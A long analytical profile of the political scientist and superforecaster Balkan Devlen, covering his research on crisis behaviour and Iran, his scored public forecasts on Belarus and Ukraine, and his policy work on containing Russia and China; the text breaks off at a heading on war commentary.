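# Balkan Devlen: international-relations scholar, superforecaster and foreign-policy analyst

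## Doctorate, university posts and academic research

Balkan Devlen is a political scientist and foreign-policy analyst who studies how leaders behave in international crises and how to forecast political events. He is a senior fellow at the Macdonald-Laurier Institute, a public-policy think tank in Ottawa. He also qualified as a "Superforecaster", the label for the most accurate participants in a forecasting tournament that US intelligence sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Before moving to Canada, he taught at universities in the United States, Turkey and Denmark.

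### Doctorate and posts

Devlen appears to have earned a doctorate from the University of Missouri. *Renegades regimes and foreign policy crises* (Devlen, 2008) poses the same puzzle, in nearly the same first-person sentences, as *Games leaders play*, a PhD dissertation in the Missouri archive. Both study the same three crises, so Devlen almost certainly wrote the dissertation too. The year of the degree is unknown, though the book suggests 2008 at the latest. The 164-page edition from August 2012 sold by the Swedish bookseller Akademibokhandeln (2012) is a reissue of the book with unchanged content.

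Carleton University's *Balkan Devlen* mentions a faculty position in the United States, and the NATO Association of Canada's *Dr. Balkan Devlen* calls him a former professor there. The university is unconfirmed but may have been Missouri, and his exact title and the dates are unknown.

Devlen worked in the department of political science and international relations at Izmir University of Economics in Turkey, for at least part of that time as an assistant professor. The university now lists him as former staff in its research repository entry *Devlen, Balkan*, and credits him with supervising four master's theses, including one from 2016 on how the Western Balkan states saw Turkish foreign policy and one from 2017 on Kenya's decision to invade Somalia. The years he arrived and left are unknown.

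Devlen was Associate Professor and Marie Skłodowska-Curie Fellow in the Department of Political Science at the University of Copenhagen, according to Ukraine Analytica's *Articles by Balkan Devlen*, an undated author page. The fellowship is a European Union grant that pays for a researcher to work in another country. He probably moved to Copenhagen after working in Izmir, where he supervised a thesis in 2017, but the date of the move is unknown. Copenhagen's research portal lists a book review that Devlen (2015) published in *International Affairs* in July 2015, but this is weak evidence that he was already working there, because universities routinely add a new colleague's older publications to such portals.

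### Why weak states risk war with strong ones

In the dissertation, Devlen examined why Saddam Hussein and Slobodan Milošević each let a crisis with the far stronger United States run on to a war they were likely to lose, when other leaders in a similar position have backed down. Devlen compared Iraq in 1991, North Korea in 1994 and Serbia in 1999. Iraq refused to leave Kuwait and Serbia refused terms over Kosovo, and the United States bombed Iraq and Serbia. North Korea signed an agreement to freeze its plutonium programme.

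A simple theory of power politics cannot easily explain these outcomes, because the balance of power was lopsided in all three crises but only two ended in war. In *Games leaders play*, Devlen explains them with a framework he calls "enhanced neoclassical realism". Neoclassical realists accept that the distribution of power limits what states can do, but hold that leaders have to perceive that distribution and get their policies past domestic politics. Devlen adds a specific theory of how leaders perceive power and another of how domestic politics constrains them.

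He studies perceptions using operational code analysis, which infers leaders' beliefs about conflict and cooperation from their public statements. For domestic politics he uses two theories. The first comes from the psychiatrist Vamik Volkan, who studied how nations and ethnic groups hold together around shared memories of triumph and injury. A leader who concedes something bound up with such a memory, as Kosovo is for many Serbs, suffers politically at home, which a comparison of military strength would not show. The second is the "logic of political survival" of Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues. In that theory leaders want above all to stay in office, and what they must do to stay there depends on how many supporters they need to keep content. A dictator who relies on a small circle of officers and relatives can lose a war and survive, as long as that circle still gets its rewards.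 Saddam Hussein, for example, lost the Gulf War in 1991 and ruled for another twelve years. For such a leader a hopeless war may be less dangerous than a humiliating settlement, which helps explain behaviour that looked irrational from Washington.

The framework's obvious weakness is its flexibility. It combines international constraints, beliefs, group identity and political survival, but covers only three cases. With so many factors, an analyst who already knows how a crisis ended can usually find a combination that fits. Applying the framework to a crisis whose outcome is still unknown would be a harder test.

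### The Iranian nuclear crisis as a game

Two years after the book, Devlen examined such a crisis in *Dealing or Dueling With the United States?* (2010), an article in *International Studies Review* that set out to explain and predict what Iran would do in the dispute over its nuclear programme. Iran was then enriching uranium in defiance of the UN Security Council. It called the programme peaceful, but Western governments suspected that it wanted at least the option of building a bomb.

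The dissertation used game theory, in which a game is any situation, however serious, where the result for each player depends on what the others choose. Its games were in extensive form, which means the crisis is drawn as a tree. One side moves, the other sees the move and answers, and each path through the branches ends in an outcome that the players rank from best to worst. The analyst solves the tree by working backwards, first finding what the last player would do at each final branch, then what the player before it should do knowing that. The results depend on the assumptions used to draw the tree, and a tree drawn by an American analyst may not match how decision-makers in Tehran see the crisis.

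Devlen deals with that problem by using operational code analysis to establish what the players believed before the crisis and to deduce from those beliefs how they are likely to act. The method goes back to studies of Soviet leaders in the early 1950s. In 1969 the political scientist Alexander George turned it into ten questions, five about how a leader sees the political world (such as whether it is hostile or friendly, and whether anyone can predict or control it) and five about which means the leader thinks are effective. Later researchers answered these questions by counting verbs. In the common version, a coder goes through a leader's speeches, marks every action the leader attributes to other states as cooperative or conflictual, and subtracts the conflictual share from the cooperative share. A leader who describes others as cooperating in 30 per cent of cases and as threatening, punishing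 or opposing in 70 per cent scores −0.4 on a scale from −1 to +1. The same count for the leader's own side shows how far he or she favours cooperation.

A standing objection to inferring leaders' beliefs from their speeches is that leaders lie and speechwriters write the speeches. Researchers in this tradition reply that even a calculated public position commits a government to something, and that patterns across many speeches are hard to fake. Neither reply fully resolves this objection for Iran, where several centres of power speak in public but not all of them make decisions.

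In the 2010 article, Devlen treats group identity and political survival as factors to watch in real time, so as to establish preferences "independent from observed behavior". This avoids circular reasoning. If an analyst infers from Iran's refusal to negotiate that it prefers deadlock, and then explains the refusal by that preference, the same reasoning will fit whatever Iran does next. The analyst can instead ask whether the public has come to treat enrichment as a matter of national honour, and whether the people who keep the leadership in power gain or lose from isolation. Both questions can be answered before Iran makes its next move, so the answers can be used to predict it.

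The main finding is that Iran's leaders would like a negotiated settlement, but they see the United States as very hostile and fear that it would exploit any sign of willingness. They stay in the deadlock because it does them relatively little harm.

A small game shows how the halves fit together. Iran chooses between holding out and offering to negotiate, and the United States answers an offer either by bargaining in good faith or by taking the concession and pressing for more. The finding implies that Iran ranks the three possible outcomes in the order settlement, deadlock, exploitation. Suppose these are worth 10, 6 and 0 to Iran (the numbers are illustrative, not Devlen's). If Iran puts the probability of American good faith at *p*, an offer is worth 10*p* on average and holding out is worth 6, so Iran makes the offer only when *p* is above 0.6. In general the threshold is (*D* − *E*)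 / (*S* − *E*), where *S*, *D* and *E* are the values of settlement, deadlock and exploitation. A leadership with a hostile picture of the United States might put *p* at 0.3. It would then expect 3 from an offer and 6 from holding out, so it would hold out even though it prefers a settlement to deadlock.

The calculation does not include the United States' real intentions. Even a sincere American government would get no offer from Iran if Iran's leaders distrusted it, which is why Devlen needs a measure of their beliefs. The formula also shows two ways to bring about an offer: reassurance raises *p*, and pressure lowers *D*. If sanctions cut the value of deadlock from 6 to 2, the threshold falls to 0.2 and the same distrustful leadership makes the offer. But sanctions may also look like proof of hostility, and if they lower *p* from 0.3 to 0.1, Iran is poorer and still makes no offer.

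In November 2013 Iran accepted an interim agreement that froze parts of its nuclear programme in exchange for limited relief from sanctions, and in July 2015 it agreed to a full settlement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. Both agreements fit the claim that Iran wanted a settlement. They also fit the claim about the cost of deadlock, since American and European sanctions had cut deeply into Iran's oil exports by 2013. They don't prove the mechanism, though. Litwak records in *Iran's Nuclear Chess* that public negotiations resumed after Hassan Rouhani won the presidency in June 2013, and the new government may simply have held different beliefs. But American and Iranian officials had met secretly in Oman before that election, which somewhat favours the cost of deadlock as the explanation.

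Litwak, by contrast, sees the nuclear question as a stand-in for a deeper one that Iran had not settled, which was whether it was still a revolutionary state opposed to an American-dominated order or an ordinary country. On that view, an agreement about centrifuges could not end the quarrel. This deeper question fits into Devlen's framework under group identity, but only as a constraint on leaders who already know they want a deal.

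The United States left the 2015 agreement in 2018, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran complied. *Survival Logic, Identity Restraint*, a paper for a January 2027 conference, traces the agreement's end through Israeli and American strikes on the main nuclear sites, the return of UN sanctions at European insistence in September 2025, and the agreement's expiry that October. *Risk Politics and the US-Israeli War on Iran*, from the Doha Institute, describes the wider war that the United States and Israel opened on Iran on 28 February 2026. The 2018 withdrawal matters most for Devlen's 2010 argument. He had found a fear that Washington would take Iran's concessions and not keep its side, and after the withdrawal that fear looked more like a reasonable estimate than a distortion.

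The finding gives the conditions under which Iran will stay out of negotiations, but no date or probability. Nobody could therefore have measured in 2013 how right or wrong it was as a prediction, a limit that matters for the rest of Devlen's career.

### Energy, the Black Sea and Turkish foreign policy

Two later articles mostly leave individual leaders aside. *The Great Game in the Levant* (2012), which Devlen wrote with Volkan Ediger and Deniz Bingöl McDonald, traces the eastern Mediterranean from the age of the trade routes to the recent oil and gas finds. It argues that the region has remained important to whichever power dominates the world, though energy has replaced trade as the reason. It also argues that the region is more peaceful when one dominant power controls it, and that conflict grows when that control weakens. The article reports both hypotheses as verified, then discusses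 the threats and opportunities for Turkey. The second hypothesis is more doubtful, because there are only a handful of changes of dominant power to compare over several centuries, and conflict may cause a hegemon to lose control rather than result from it.

The 2014 article, written with Tatiana Coutto, is about the European Union's environmental policy in the Black Sea. Devlen and Coutto trace the EU's interest in the region to its wish to count as a global actor, its growing legal ties with neighbouring states, and enlargement, which gave it a shoreline there. They then ask how far an effective environmental policy would strengthen the EU's "actorness", the scholarly term for the capacity to act in world politics as a single agent with its own purposes. Their approach is institutionalist, so they base their explanation on rules and organisations, rather than on beliefs as in the work on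 Iran. Devlen was also a Black Sea Young Reformers Fellow in 2012.

He returned to neoclassical realism in *Man vs. the system*, a book chapter with Özgür Özdamar of Bilkent University on Turkey's policy towards the Middle East during the Arab uprisings. Özdamar and Devlen (2018) argue that Turkey's position as a middle power cannot explain this policy on its own. The explanation must also include how decision-makers perceived events, which historical analogies and mental shortcuts they relied on, and the pressures they faced from elections, public opinion, the border cities and the country's ethnic and religious make-up. The chapter applies the argument of Devlen's dissertation, ten years later, to an ally of the United States. It lists more causes than the Iran article, which makes the account richer and harder to prove wrong. The Kenyan thesis Devlen supervised in Izmir also took a neoclassical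 realist approach, so he was evidently teaching the theory as well as using it.

By the time of the Copenhagen post, his stated interests were the role of individual leaders, the future of international order and political warfare. An undated article on political warfare for Ukraine Analytica covers Russian information operations in Turkey. The stated reason for studying Turkey was that most research had looked only at the West and Russia's immediate neighbours.

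Devlen's body of academic work is small. Izmir University of Economics lists 18 items, four of them articles, with 24 Scopus citations, 11 of them to the Iran article. The list may well omit work from his other posts. Many of the other listed items are book reviews on the same interests: honour in Russian foreign policy (2013), American grand strategy (2015), vulnerable American allies (2016) and the psychology of statesmen (2017).

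In 2016 Devlen reviewed *Pivotal Countries, Alternate Futures*, a book on using scenarios to manage American strategy. Scenarios are the main tool of strategic foresight, which prepares an organisation for several possible futures without assigning each a probability. The review is an early sign of his interest in foresight, but only a slight one, because the tournament in which he became a Superforecaster had ended the year before. His teaching is better evidence. The NATO Association of Canada reports that as a professor he taught graduate courses on geopolitical forecasting, strategic foresight, and global catastrophic and existential risks, as well as a more conventional course on transatlantic security.

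## Becoming a Superforecaster, and the public forecasts

The Good Judgment Project, in which Devlen later took part, required the dates and probabilities that his 2010 prediction about Iran had lacked.

### The Good Judgment Project

The project was one of five teams in the 2011–2015 tournament sponsored by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds speculative research for the US intelligence agencies. Forecasters gave probabilities on questions such as whether the euro would fall below $1.20 within a year, and over four years they made more than a million forecasts on 500 questions, according to *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision*.

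Most of the events were between a month and a year away. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) explains that the organisers chose questions on which a reasonable answer would fall between 10 and 90 per cent. Otherwise, forecasters could have built up good scores on near-certainties.

The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the project and recruited thousands of volunteers online, of whom 83 per cent were men and 57 per cent had postgraduate training. For its official forecasts, the team combined the volunteers' probabilities and then moved the result further from 50 per cent. It did this because each volunteer knew only part of the evidence and so estimated cautiously, which made the average more cautious than the evidence as a whole justified. The team beat the official control group by 60 per cent in the first year and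 by 78 per cent in the second, after which it was the only team left in the tournament.

Those percentages are apparently reductions in the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Overconfidence worsens the score on average. If the real chance of an event is 60 per cent, a forecaster who says so can expect a score of 0.24, compared with about 0.26 for saying 75 per cent and 0.4 for claiming certainty.

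The tournament used the original version of the score, which also counts the squared gap for the event not happening and so doubles the result on a yes-or-no question. On that scale, someone who always says 80 per cent and is right 80 per cent of the time averages 0.32, which Kokotajlo places roughly in the middle of the field. Doug Lorch, the best individual in the second year, scored 0.14.

Each year the project named the most accurate 2 per cent of its volunteers superforecasters and put them in teams together for the following year. Devlen became one, according to a profile on the Statecraft website, but it is not known when he joined the project or qualified. If he came through the usual selection, he qualified between 2012 and 2015. Volunteers could qualify after one good season, as Robert de Neufville told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours he had done after joining in about the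 third year.

### What the title shows about accuracy

In at least one season, Devlen was probably more accurate on political questions with short deadlines than about 98 per cent of a large, well-educated group. The superforecaster title does not show by how much, and none of his profiles gives his Brier score.

With thousands of entrants, some people will reach the top 2 per cent by luck. But about 70 per cent of one year's superforecasters reached the top again the next year, compared with the 2 per cent or so expected from luck alone. That comparison somewhat overstates their individual skill, because by then the project had put them in elite teams, and teams were on average 23 per cent more accurate than individuals. Among all forecasters, however, the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next was 0.65, which luck cannot explain. Skill therefore accounts for much of the result,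 though about three in ten superforecasters lost their status within a year, and Devlen's qualifying season was more than a decade ago.

The most famous claim made for superforecasters, that they beat professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified information, is harder to defend. Tetlock's own claim was narrower. He said that the project did 25 or 30 per cent better than a prediction market inside the intelligence community, where analysts traded contracts that paid out if an event occurred, so the price served as a probability. He added that superforecasters beat the project's own prediction market, made up of volunteers, by about the same margin. This suggests that the two markets were about equally accurate, so part of the gap between superforecasters and analysts may come from how the forecasts were pooled rather than who made them.

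Tetlock stated that a commitment to updating one's beliefs and improving oneself predicts who becomes a superforecaster about three times as strongly as intelligence does. Kokotajlo also looked for the data behind this statement, but found neither the data nor a definition of that commitment that would make it measurable.

Defenders can reply that the central finding does not depend on the analysts. Within the project, teams of superforecasters beat prediction markets by 15 to 30 per cent, and superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead. These results seem to show that the skill exists, but the tournament hardly tested forecasts of distant events, and Kokotajlo notes that geopolitics becomes much harder to predict five or more years out. The results therefore give little support to a Superforecaster's view of the international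 order in 2040.

### Theory, forecasting and universities

On 19 February 2021, Devlen was the guest on the first episode of a weekly podcast from Global Guessing, a forecasting site run by Clay Graubard and Andrew Eaddy. In the 49-minute episode, they discussed how he came to quantified forecasting and became a Superforecaster, how social science theories can be used in predictions, why forecasting has so little presence in universities, and how some past predictions turned out.

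The role of theory in forecasting is an awkward subject for a scholar of international relations. In an earlier and much smaller tournament, from 1987 to 2003, Tetlock found that many experts did worse than chance and that all of them did worse than simple algorithms. The weakest, whom he called hedgehogs, applied one big idea to everything, a habit that an academic career in theory tends to reward. The better ones, whom he called foxes, drew on many small ideas and doubted their ability to predict.

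Tetlock still sees a use for them because they work out detailed causal models that foxes can borrow and weigh against one another. Devlen's work on Iran could be used this way. A forecaster asked whether Iran would enter talks within a year might begin with how often governments under sanctions have done so, say 20 per cent of the time. The forecaster might then lower that estimate if an analysis of speeches found deep distrust of Washington, or raise it if economic pain was growing. Starting with similar past cases matters. When forecasters in the project reported which of their training principles they had used, only the use of comparison classes, meaning sets of such cases, correlated positively and significantly with accuracy.

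The episode's title mentions incentives, and some of those at universities discourage forecasting. Academics advance by publishing explanations, and an article on why a war broke out has no set date when it will be proved right or wrong. A forecast can embarrass its author within months, and even a correct one adds nothing to theory on its own.

### The 2020 forecasts

Devlen started a free newsletter, *Hindsight 20/20*, in July 2020 and published ten posts in it over the next twenty months. On 5 August he forecast a "politico-legal crisis" in the United States around the presidential election. On 17 August, eight days after a disputed election set off mass protests in Belarus, he set out four possible fates for its ruler, Alexander Lukashenko, which he called "Lukashescu, Lukanovych, Lukassad, or Lukaduro".

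The names refer to Nicolae Ceaușescu of Romania, whom soldiers shot in 1989; Viktor Yanukovych of Ukraine, who fled to Russia in 2014; Bashar al-Assad of Syria, who was then surviving a civil war with Russian help; and Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela, who was then waiting out protests and sanctions. Devlen returned to both crises on 29 October, five days before the American vote.

Both turned out roughly as the headlines suggested. Donald Trump lost, fought the result in court and left office two weeks after his supporters stormed the Capitol. Lukashenko jailed his opponents and stayed in power with Russian support, making him closest to the Maduro of 2020. In 2025 the Dutch research institute Clingendael still built its scenarios for Belarus around the stability of his regime.

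The headlines of these posts give no probabilities, however, so they can't be scored. Even with a probability, "politico-legal crisis" would be hard to score, because people can disagree about when a legal fight becomes a crisis. Good Judgment Inc, the company that grew out of the project, asked its Superforecasters a question that was much easier to score. *Who will win the 2020 United States presidential election?* (2021) offered three possible answers and resolved in favour of the Democratic nominee. But it didn't cover what Trump would do next, which was what interested Devlen. Forecasters often face this trade-off, because the easiest questions to score may not be the most important.

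The Belarus post looks more like strategic foresight than forecasting because it describes four possible outcomes without giving their probabilities. *Four Scenarios for the Crisis in Belarus* (2020), published ten days later by the German foreign-policy think tank DGAP, took the same form. In one of its scenarios, "Frozen Belarus", the regime survives with Russian help and without a bloody crackdown. Specialists usually treat foresight and forecasting as separate methods. For example, fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* puts human forecasting, statistical prediction and foresight in separate categories, each with its own body of research.

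On 13 October 2020 Devlen proposed combining forecasting and foresight in what he called "probabilistic foresight", a shortened method meant to keep "80% of the benefits". One way to combine them is to write mutually exclusive scenarios that cover every possibility, give them probabilities that add up to 100 per cent, and watch for events that are far likelier in one scenario than in the others. Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst gives Lukashenko a 20 per cent chance of falling and an 80 per cent chance of surviving. The analyst expects police units to defect in half the futures where he falls, but in only 5 per cent of those where he survives. If the units do defect, the chance of his fall rises to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.04), or about 71 per cent. Without probabilities, the analyst would know to watch the police but not how far to change the estimate.

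The Good Judgment Project had earlier done something similar. It taught scenario-building and probabilistic reasoning as separate modules in its first year and later merged them.

### Ukraine, February 2022

Devlen posted nothing in the newsletter for 15 months after the October 2020 update. He returned on 6 February 2022, with Russian forces massed around Ukraine, and put the chance of Russian military action at 70 per cent and of "a proper ground invasion" at 50 per cent. On 12 February he raised his forecast to 75 per cent. The headline called the event an invasion, but the opening lines, reproduced in Reletter's newsletter directory under *Hindsight 20/20*, define it more broadly as military action involving ground troops before 1 April. That definition would include an official Russian move into the part of the Donbas that Russia already controlled in practice.

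Action by ground troops is narrower than military action in general and broader than a proper invasion, so on 6 February Devlen should have put its probability between 50 and 70 per cent. His estimate of 75 per cent six days later was therefore 5 to 25 points higher.

On 18 February he wrote that the Donbas increasingly looked like the place where things would start, and asked whether they would end there. Three days later Russia recognised the two separatist republics there, and columns of Russian troops crossed the border as "peacekeepers", Barbashin reported at the time in *Putin in the Donbass*. Devlen's forecast, as worded, had already come true. By 23 February, the day before the full invasion began, he had moved on, in a newspaper column, to how the West should respond.

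Good Judgment's public forecasting site, Good Judgment Open (2021), ran its own question on the invasion. It defined invading as sending national ground forces into Ukraine without Kyiv's consent, and said accusations about Crimea would not count. The move into the Donbas seems to meet that definition too, yet on 22 February the administrators reminded forecasters that the question was still open, and its closing time was early on 24 February. Even a carefully worded question may need someone to judge the outcome, and in a newsletter only the author can do that.

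A forecast of 75 per cent for an event that happened scores (0.75 − 1)², or 0.0625. A forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25 whatever happens. If Russia had held back until April, Devlen would have scored 0.5625, more than twice as bad as a 50 per cent forecast. His two forecasts of 6 February score 0.09 for military action and 0.25 for a ground invasion. The tournament's two-outcome version doubles all these scores.

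He did better than many specialists. *Utility-based predictions of military escalation*, a journal article on what experts wrote that winter, finds that analysts thought an invasion unlikely largely because Russia stood to lose so much. They had underestimated the regime's growing willingness to take risks and how badly it understood Ukraine and the West. Devlen's dissertation on Saddam Hussein and Milošević had argued against this kind of reasoning.

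His record is less striking when compared with other forecasters'. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, passed 50 per cent on 18 January and 75 per cent on 19 February, according to *Predicting a global catastrophe*. Devlen was still at 50 per cent for a ground invasion on 6 February. He reached 75 per cent a week before the crowd, but possibly for a more likely event, since his definition included the Donbas.

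One crisis cannot establish a track record, and Devlen's three numbers all concern the same war, so they are closer to one test than three. If one forecaster gives an event a 75 per cent chance, another gives it 50, and it happens, the evidence favours the first by only 1.5 to 1. If both keep giving those same probabilities for unrelated events and 18 out of 24 happen, the odds rise to about 23 to 1.

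He also chose his questions and when to write. Someone who publishes forecasts only when a crisis looks imminent may never give probabilities for the many quieter ones, so readers cannot know how accurate those forecasts would have been. In a tournament, the organisers set the questions and many people answer the same ones, which makes it possible to distinguish skill from easy questions. Success on one question may not even carry over to the next. *Mantic Monday 3/14/22* (2022), an Astral Codex Ten blog post that tracks prediction sites, shows that forecasters gave Kyiv, which did not fall, a 69 per cent chance of falling by April just after the invasion began, and a 14 per cent chance two weeks later.

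### Work for Good Judgment Inc

Tetlock and Mellers co-founded Good Judgment Inc to sell forecasts and training, and "Superforecaster" is now its trademark. Good Judgment's *Forecasting Services* describes a network of nearly 200 Superforecasters and makes the sales claim that they beat "all head-to-head competitors".

Devlen had joined them by February 2021, when the podcast introduced him as a Superforecaster for the company. An older profile from the Macdonald-Laurier Institute calls him an expert forecaster and senior consultant at the company, while the Statecraft profile, which dates from June 2025 or later, calls him an "expert forecaster and trainer". His job may not have changed, because Longterm Wiki's *Our Team*, a copy of the company's staff page from 20 March 2026, still lists him as a senior consultant. The company's published forecast on the 2020 election combined many Superforecasters'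 estimates, so it cannot be used to judge how accurate any one of them was.

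## The Macdonald-Laurier Institute, later roles and work on AI

Around the time of his public forecasts in 2020, Devlen moved from university research in Denmark to policy work in Ottawa. He has worked there mainly at the Macdonald-Laurier Institute, a charity that works on all areas of Canadian federal policy, calls itself non-partisan and accepts no government money for its research.

### From Copenhagen to Ottawa

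Devlen moved to Canada in or around 2020. A University of Copenhagen course description for 2019–20, *Thinking the Unthinkable*, lists him as coordinator and lecturer. By late summer 2020 he was teaching at Carleton University in Ottawa. For his course there, *Security Challenges from the Baltics to the Eastern Mediterranean*, he planned six weeks on threats to NATO around the Baltic, the Black Sea and the eastern Mediterranean. He had already written about two of those seas in his research. The students wrote a policy brief for NATO's governing council and played a wargame of an international crisis. The classes were online, so he may have taught them before he settled in Canada.

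His first dated work for the Macdonald-Laurier Institute is a chapter on how Russia and China subvert the international order, in *Know Thy Enemies* (Blank, Cole and Devlen, 2020), a collection the institute published in September 2020. He was probably a senior fellow by then, and certainly by 18 March 2021, when the institute used that title for him in a press release. At that time he also directed Carleton's Centre in Modern Turkish Studies and was an adjunct research professor at its school of international affairs. The date he left the Turkish centre is unknown.

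Some of his early commentary for the institute followed from his forecasts. In the autumn of 2020, after predicting in his newsletter a "politico-legal crisis" around the American election, he urged Canada to start making contingency plans for every outcome. The advice holds up even if the crisis was unlikely, because the United States buys about three quarters of Canada's exports and even a 10 per cent chance of serious disorder there would justify a plan.

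Devlen later became director of the institute's Transatlantic Program, probably between September 2022, when the institute called him simply a senior fellow, and 15 November 2024, the date of a Carleton University page that lists him as director. He probably left the post between then and December 2025. By 5 December 2025 the institute's website listed the programme among its past projects, and another Carleton page, saved that month, describes him as "previously" its director. The starting date is less certain, because the institute may just have used his shorter title in 2022. Its profile of him still listed him as director in July 2026, but that is almost certainly out of date.

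### The case for containing Russia and China together

Devlen's main policy paper for the institute is *Facing the Authoritarian Challenge* (Devlen, 2021), which expands on his chapter in the collection. He argues that Russia and China are moving closer for reasons that will outlast their disagreements. The two governments share a "neo-authoritarian" ideology, in which a strong leader is necessary for economic growth, the safety of the regime and success abroad. Under this ideology, the leader's interests and the country's are the same, so a threat to Vladimir Putin or Xi Jinping looks like a threat to Russia or China.

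Both leaders also think that power is moving away from the West, and both want to speed this up. Xi is impatient because he thinks China's time has come. Putin is in a hurry because Russia has recovered some of its strength but will not recover much more, so he has only a few years to shape the new order.

The most important step in Devlen's argument is that dictatorships cannot live with successful democracies, which threaten their survival by showing people at home that there is another way to live. Taiwan has this effect on China, and the freer post-Soviet states have it on Russia. Democracies can live with dictatorships and object only to what they do abroad. On this view, no "grand bargain" is possible, because the West could remove the threat to the two regimes only by ceasing to be democratic.

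This claim is too strong for dictatorships in general. Saudi Arabia has relied on American protection for decades, and Vietnam, a one-party communist state, has moved closer to Washington because it fears China. The claim is more convincing for Russia and China, which have democratic neighbours that share their language or history. But then a bargain fails for the narrower reason that Moscow and Beijing would want control over those neighbours and the West should not grant it.

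The argument builds on Devlen's dissertation, which also assumed that leaders put their own survival first. The dissertation used that assumption to explain why some leaders fought and another settled, but in the 2021 paper it leads only to lasting hostility. Devlen also no longer codes speeches to measure leaders' beliefs. He relies on other scholars' readings of Communist Party documents and Kremlin propaganda, which leaves open how firmly either leader believes in Western decline and what might change his mind.

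Devlen looks for evidence of the alignment in defence, human rights and control of the internet. Russia sells China advanced weapons and lets Chinese forces train with its combat-tested troops, while China provides capital and electronic components that Russia used to buy from the West. Chinese forces joined Russia's big annual exercises in 2018 and 2019. At the United Nations, the two governments have worked to eliminate or defund hundreds of human rights posts. They also promote internet rules that put state control ahead of the free flow of information. Devlen doesn't expect a formal alliance, because Russia's main concern is Europe and China's is the Pacific, and neither needs the other's protection.

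Devlen accepts that much of this happens without coordination, but says it matters little because the result is the same. It matters quite a lot for policy, however, because the West can try to disrupt coordination between Russia and China if it exists, but doing so achieves nothing if they simply want the same things.

He also lists the frictions between China and Russia. China is now the much stronger partner, copies Russian weapons and competes with Russia for influence in Central Asia. Russia arms India and Vietnam, which both worry about China, and guards its Arctic sovereignty against outsiders such as China. He concludes that none of this will break the alignment in the short or medium term, and that the West has to assume it will continue for the next decade.

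Devlen was working as a professional forecaster at the time, but he gave no probability for this forecast. He could have turned part of it into a question with a clear answer. For example, the paper cites a finding that neither country had supported a UN Security Council resolution that the other opposed, and he could have estimated the probability that this would still be true in March 2031.

### Four strategies

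Devlen considers four responses. The West could wait for the alignment to fall apart, try to win Russia over with concessions (which he calls a wedge strategy), limit the damage in chosen areas while exploiting tensions between the two countries, or contain both at once. The American analysts Andrea Kendall-Taylor and David Shullman proposed the third option, "selective mitigation", for the United States.

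Devlen argues against waiting for Russia and China to split, because both governments remember how their split in the late 1950s hurt them and had been cooperating since soon after the Cold War. He also argues against trying to draw Russia away from China. An offer would have to be large enough for Russia to accept, small enough for the West to accept, and credible to Putin. Russia would want, at a minimum, a recognised sphere of influence and an end to Western support for democracy in and around Russia. Devlen thinks neither Europe nor North America could agree to that, and that Putin would expect a trick even if they did.

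The problem of trust is the same one that Devlen found in Iran. The less Putin trusts the West, the more a deal has to offer him, but his distrust doesn't increase what the West is able to offer. If staying with China is worth 6 to him and a broken Western deal is worth nothing (illustrative numbers again), a deal that is kept has to be worth more than 10 if he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the West will keep its word, and more than 20 if he thinks the chance is 30 per cent.

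Another way to split the two countries is to make the partnership with China worth less. In the same calculation, if its value falls from 6 to 3, a deal worth just over 10 is enough even at 30 per cent. Selective mitigation aims at something like this. Containment may have the opposite effect, because Russia needs China more when it is cut off from Western markets. Devlen's own evidence suggests this too. He writes that defence cooperation grew particularly after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and that Western sanctions led Russia to turn to China for components. He would answer that the two regimes were going to align anyway. The growth after 2014 fits both explanations, so the paper doesn't settle whether pressure on Russia drives it towards China.

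Devlen recommends combining selective mitigation by the United States with "dual containment" by a wider group of democracies. He takes the idea of containment from George Kennan, the American diplomat who in 1947 proposed a patient, long-term effort to check Soviet expansion. He rules out seeking regime change or starting a military confrontation. The democracies would coordinate through a semi-formal body modelled on the G7, with India and South Korea added. NATO and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, would plan the response. Members would support the countries most exposed to Russia and China, defend human rights at the UN, move strategic supply chains out of China and buy less Russian energy. They would also refuse to make concessions elsewhere in return for help with climate change or pandemics, on the grounds that Russia and China need that help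 too.

The paper's advice on energy proved sound. Within a year of its publication, Russia had invaded Ukraine and European governments were hurrying to replace Russian gas. In May 2022 the Latvian prime minister, Krišjānis Kariņš, visited the institute and encouraged Canada to help secure Europe's energy supply.

Other parts of the strategy look weaker. Devlen wants to counter the two powers in every domain and region, with Canada and Europe filling the gaps that the United States leaves, but he doesn't say which gaps Canada should fill or what filling them would cost. India is an odd partner for containing Russia because, as he points out, it buys Russian weapons. It also bought large amounts of Russian oil after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

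The strategy also depends on American leadership. By early 2022 Devlen was writing that the United States was in a "once-in-a-generation political crisis" that would fester for years. In 2025 Washington put tariffs on Canada and opened direct talks with Moscow over Ukraine. The 2021 paper lacks an account of what the other democracies would do without the United States, which a plan for Canada now needs.

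### How close are Russia and China?

Other specialists have seen the relationship as much looser, though not in reply to Devlen. Brookings' *The limits of authoritarian compatibility*, from June 2020, calls the friendship between Xi and Putin an unreliable basis for a closer partnership. On this view, China cares more about settling its trade disputes with the United States than about backing Russia in a confrontation it can't win. In *Wary embrace author responds*, Lo argues that Russia and China challenge Western interests more through their separate actions than through their partnership.

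The war in Ukraine suggests that Devlen was mostly right that the alignment would last. Russia and China declared a friendship with "no limits" three weeks before the invasion, and Chinese trade then helped Russia withstand sanctions. But the sceptics were right that China would limit what it risked for Russia. It has not recognised Russia's annexations of Ukrainian territory, and it has kept trading with Europe. Lo's point also holds, since Putin made the decision to invade. The Lowy Institute's *The rise of authoritarian cooperation* finds that the war accelerated a trend that began before 2022 and will continue after the fighting ends, but that this cooperation is unlikely to transform the world order soon.

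### Commentary on the war

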